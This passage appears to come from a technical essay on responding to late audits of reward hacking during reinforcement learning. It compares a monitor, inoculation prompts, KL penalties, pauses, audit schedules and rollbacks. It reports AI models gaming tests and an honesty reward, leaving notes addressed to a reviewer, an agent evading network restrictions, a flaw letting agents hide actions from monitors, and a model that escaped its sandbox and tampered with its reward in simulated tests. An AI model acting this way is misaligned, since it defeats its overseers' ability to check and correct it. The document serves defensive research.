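The 2025 monitors were also in place while the policy was still learning the exploit, whereas a late verdict often concerns a policy that already cheats. Suppose 90% of attempts use the exploit, and a new monitor removes nine-tenths of those attempts with no false alarms. Almost half of the remaining attempts would still use the exploit, and the batch would shrink to about a fifth of its size. Screening is therefore a poor first response to an exploit that has already taken over.

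### Training a monitor for the whole family

A monitor for a whole family of exploits can stay useful longer than a rule against one command. Expert labels supply the examples for it, but it must also detect exploits that are not among them, which is difficult.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* describes a method, ARA, that collects examples in advance. A "hacker" model learns to fool a fixed reward model, while an auditor learns to distinguish its exploits from genuine answers by reading the reward model's internal activations. The researchers then freeze the auditor and use it to train a separate policy:

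training reward = original reward × A^γ

A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, and γ controls how severely a low estimate cuts the reward. With γ at 3, the setting for code, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 73% of its reward and one with A = 0.2 keeps less than 1%. The table gives the coding results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training method | Answers that game the tests | Problems solved on hidden tests |
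|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No protection | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Limit on how far the policy moves | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's exploits | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor learns nothing new while the policy trains. The researchers argue that it can cope because its hacker tried harder to avoid detection than an ordinary policy would. They also criticise a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, but the same objection applies to a frozen auditor.

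Their closest test of unfamiliar exploits used an auditor trained on one kind of cheating to detect another. They measured detection by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On code, an auditor trained on coding exploits scored 0.84, while auditors trained on flattery and on needlessly long answers scored 0.58 and 0.55. Using the coding auditor cut gaming of the tests from 61.3% to 19.6%, but using the flattery and length auditors cut it only to 48.2% and 51.6%.

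The auditors may have contributed little even to that smaller reduction. A limit on movement alone reduced gaming by Llama-2-7B from 60.8% to 47.9%, and ARA includes a similar limit. But two coding exploits usually have more in common than flattery and a rewritten test, so these results may underestimate the reduction for a new coding exploit. A team could check its own monitor by training it on all the known exploits except one and testing whether it detects the one left out.

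Labels for an exploit are worth keeping even after the policy has dropped it. The ARA auditor trained partly on a store of 1,000 past exploits that it had found hard to detect. When the researchers cut the store to 250, gaming rose from 18.4% to 25.0%.

ARA took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. It also has to read a reward model's internal activations, which a plain test suite does not have. Monitors built on other signals can also use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

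A monitor can't detect an action that never reaches it. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

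### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

In inoculation prompting, the training prompt includes an instruction that presents the unwanted behaviour as acceptable or even desired. Developers hope the model will associate the behaviour with that instruction and not repeat it when the instruction is absent. A general instruction does not require anyone to catch each exploit, so developers can use it before experts have labelled anything, and audit delay matters less.

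Wong and colleagues found that this gave incomplete protection. In some runs the model rarely hacked in later tests, but in others it learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt also described the loophole, and it reduced coding performance the most. A team can write such a specific prompt only if it already knows the exploit, which removes much of the method's advantage.

The researchers cite work by Anthropic in which inoculation prompting stopped reward hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour. Preventing that spread may be a more realistic aim than stopping the exploit, since the policy can still earn reward by cheating during training. A team using this method would still need to fix the task to get the policy to learn honest solutions.

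### Limiting how far the policy can move

Developers often penalize a model for moving away from a reference model during training. They subtract from the reward a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The reference is usually the model from before reinforcement learning, but a team could use the last audited checkpoint to limit changes between audit rounds.

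In the ARA experiments, this limit cut Llama-3.1-8B's gaming from 56.9% to 43.7%. But it also cut the model's gain in hidden-test performance by about two-fifths, from 5.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

The limit works poorly because an exploit can depend on a single decision. Suppose the policy raises its rate of early exits from 1% to 60% and changes nothing else. The divergence is:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.99) ≈ 2.1

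With β at 0.05, the value used in the final stage of ARA, the penalty is about 0.1 points per attempt. If early exits earn 1 point and replace failures that earn nothing, the average reward rises by 0.59, far more than the penalty, so training still favors the exploit. A β large enough to prevent this would also block many useful changes, since learning to repair software may alter thousands of tokens. A limit on movement can slow exploits down but will not reliably stop them.

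### Pausing the run

A pause gives experts and engineers time but doesn't undo any training, so an exploit the policy has already learned will still be there when the run restarts. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training in 2026, mostly because of security and containment problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze in April and a pause in the summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the company restarted its large run.

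| Period in 2026 | Company | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its production training environments | About a month |
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
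| September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |

Anthropic's April freeze is the closest match to an audit that cannot keep up. The company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and people had to resolve each automatic flag. So it stopped changing the environments, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before use. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks.

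A freeze on new environments can clear a backlog, but the backlog will return if reviewers are no faster afterwards. Suppose a team creates 50 environments a week and can review 40. A four-week freeze lets it review 160 from the backlog, but the backlog then grows by 10 a week, so it regains those 160 in sixteen weeks. The reviews must also be accurate. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

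Pausing a training run can also delay a product's release. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and further safety work had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. The company has not said how much of the delay the pause caused.

A team also needs to decide in advance who can stop a run. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, the responsible teams should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions during a training task and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and that confusion followed over whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer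 acknowledged the alert. A run with half-hour steps would have made about five more updates in that time.

OpenAI then extended the pause to its other most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

### Holding updates until experts finish

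A team can train for a few steps and then wait for an audit before continuing. If the audit finds an exploit, the team discards those steps, fixes the environment and repeats them.

Suppose a run has 30 steps of six hours each, and every audit takes 48 hours. Without audits, the run takes 7.5 days. If the team audits every k steps, the time in hours is:

total time = 30 × 6 + (30/k) × 48

Auditing every step takes 67.5 days, and auditing every fifth step takes 19.5. The table adds the time for one failed audit, assuming the environment can be fixed immediately. The team then has to repeat k steps and one audit.

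| Steps between audits | No exploit found | One failed audit | Most steps to discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5 days | 69.75 days | 1 |
| 5 | 19.5 days | 22.75 days | 5 |
| 10 | 13.5 days | 18 days | 10 |
| 15 | 11.5 days | 17.25 days | 15 |
| 30 | 9.5 days | 19 days | 30 |

With one failed audit, stopping every 15 steps is the fastest of these schedules. With three, stopping every ten steps would be fastest, at 27 days. A team that expects many exploits should therefore audit more often, but auditing every step takes a lot of extra time to reduce the number of steps it might have to discard.

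Training while the experts read often takes less time than waiting for their verdict. If the team draws a sample every five steps and keeps training, the run takes 9.5 days, including the final audit, when no audit fails. One failed audit raises this to 12.75 days. The team may have to discard 13 steps instead of five, because the run completes another eight during the 48-hour audit. The team also needs enough experts for overlapping audits, since it draws a new sample every 30 hours.

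Pausing training until the verdict arrives makes more sense when the steps taken while waiting could cause harm that deleting the model would not undo, such as an agent breaking into outside systems. It may also suit a team with other work for its hardware. In either case, a rare exploit that the audit sample misses will still earn reward when training resumes.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

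Rolling back to a checkpoint from before an exploit spread removes what the policy has since learned from the exploit, but it also removes the legitimate progress made over the same period.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared and changed the environments before resuming training.

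This is a documented case of a rollback after reward hacking, but Anthropic does not say how quickly the habits spread or whether other habits replaced them. The loss was fairly small because the company noticed early. The verdict alone would take more than seven and a half days to arrive in the earlier example, where the expert audit had a delay of 366 half-hour steps.

The right checkpoint to roll back to depends on how fast the exploit grew. If its odds rose by 8% per step and half of all attempts now use it, it appeared in 1% of attempts about 60 steps ago and in 0.1% about 90 steps ago. If the team has blocked the exploit, going back the extra 30 steps may not be worth the lost training. If the exploit still works, even the original model may not be a safe starting point, since Qwen3-4B hardly ever tried the test-function exploit before training and still learned it.

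Before restarting, the team should search the discarded trajectories for every exploit it can find. If it closes only exploit A, the rerun may reach exploit B sooner. The search should start with trajectories from well before the estimated start of A, because such estimates can be very inaccurate. The team can also use the discarded trajectories to test the new monitor.

A rollback is easier to justify when reward hacking may have changed more than the behaviour experts labelled. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The model misbehaved less before this training. Blocking the original exploits might leave some of the general tendency to cheat, but returning to the earlier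 checkpoint would remove it. The experiment used many hackable environments at once, so it doesn't show that brief exposure to one exploit would have the same effect.

A clean audit after a repair is also weak reassurance. In its assessment of the summer's cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

OpenAI went further after the September incident and decided not to resume training the model involved. The reward signal had already penalised the behaviour correctly, so fixing the reward could not have solved the problem. OpenAI was responding to an agent that had crossed a security boundary, and the same step would be excessive for most coding exploits.

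### Choosing a response

How to respond to a late verdict depends on whether the policy still uses the exploit, how much training the exploit has influenced, and whether the harm extends beyond the model. The boundaries in the table are rough judgements that no experiment has tested. "Short" means the audit delay is at most about a quarter of the exploit's lifetime.

| Audit delay compared with exploit lifetime | Harm before discovery | Response |
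|---|---|---|
| Short | The exploit is still rare | Close the route, correct the rewards of new attempts and continue |
| Short | The exploit supplies most of the reward | Pause, fix the environment and return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread |
| About equal | Honest performance is still improving | Measure current use before applying a penalty; train a family monitor and sample more often |
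| About equal | Honest performance has stalled or fallen | Pause and search stored trajectories for a replacement; roll back if exploits drove many of the updates |
| Longer | The policy has moved to honest work | Close the old route, keep the labels for a monitor and continue |
| Longer | The policy has moved to another exploit | Pause and audit fresh attempts; return to a checkpoint from before the earliest damaging exploit, then train in audited blocks |
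| Any | The agent has affected systems outside its task | Stop the run at once, contain the damage and consider discarding the model |
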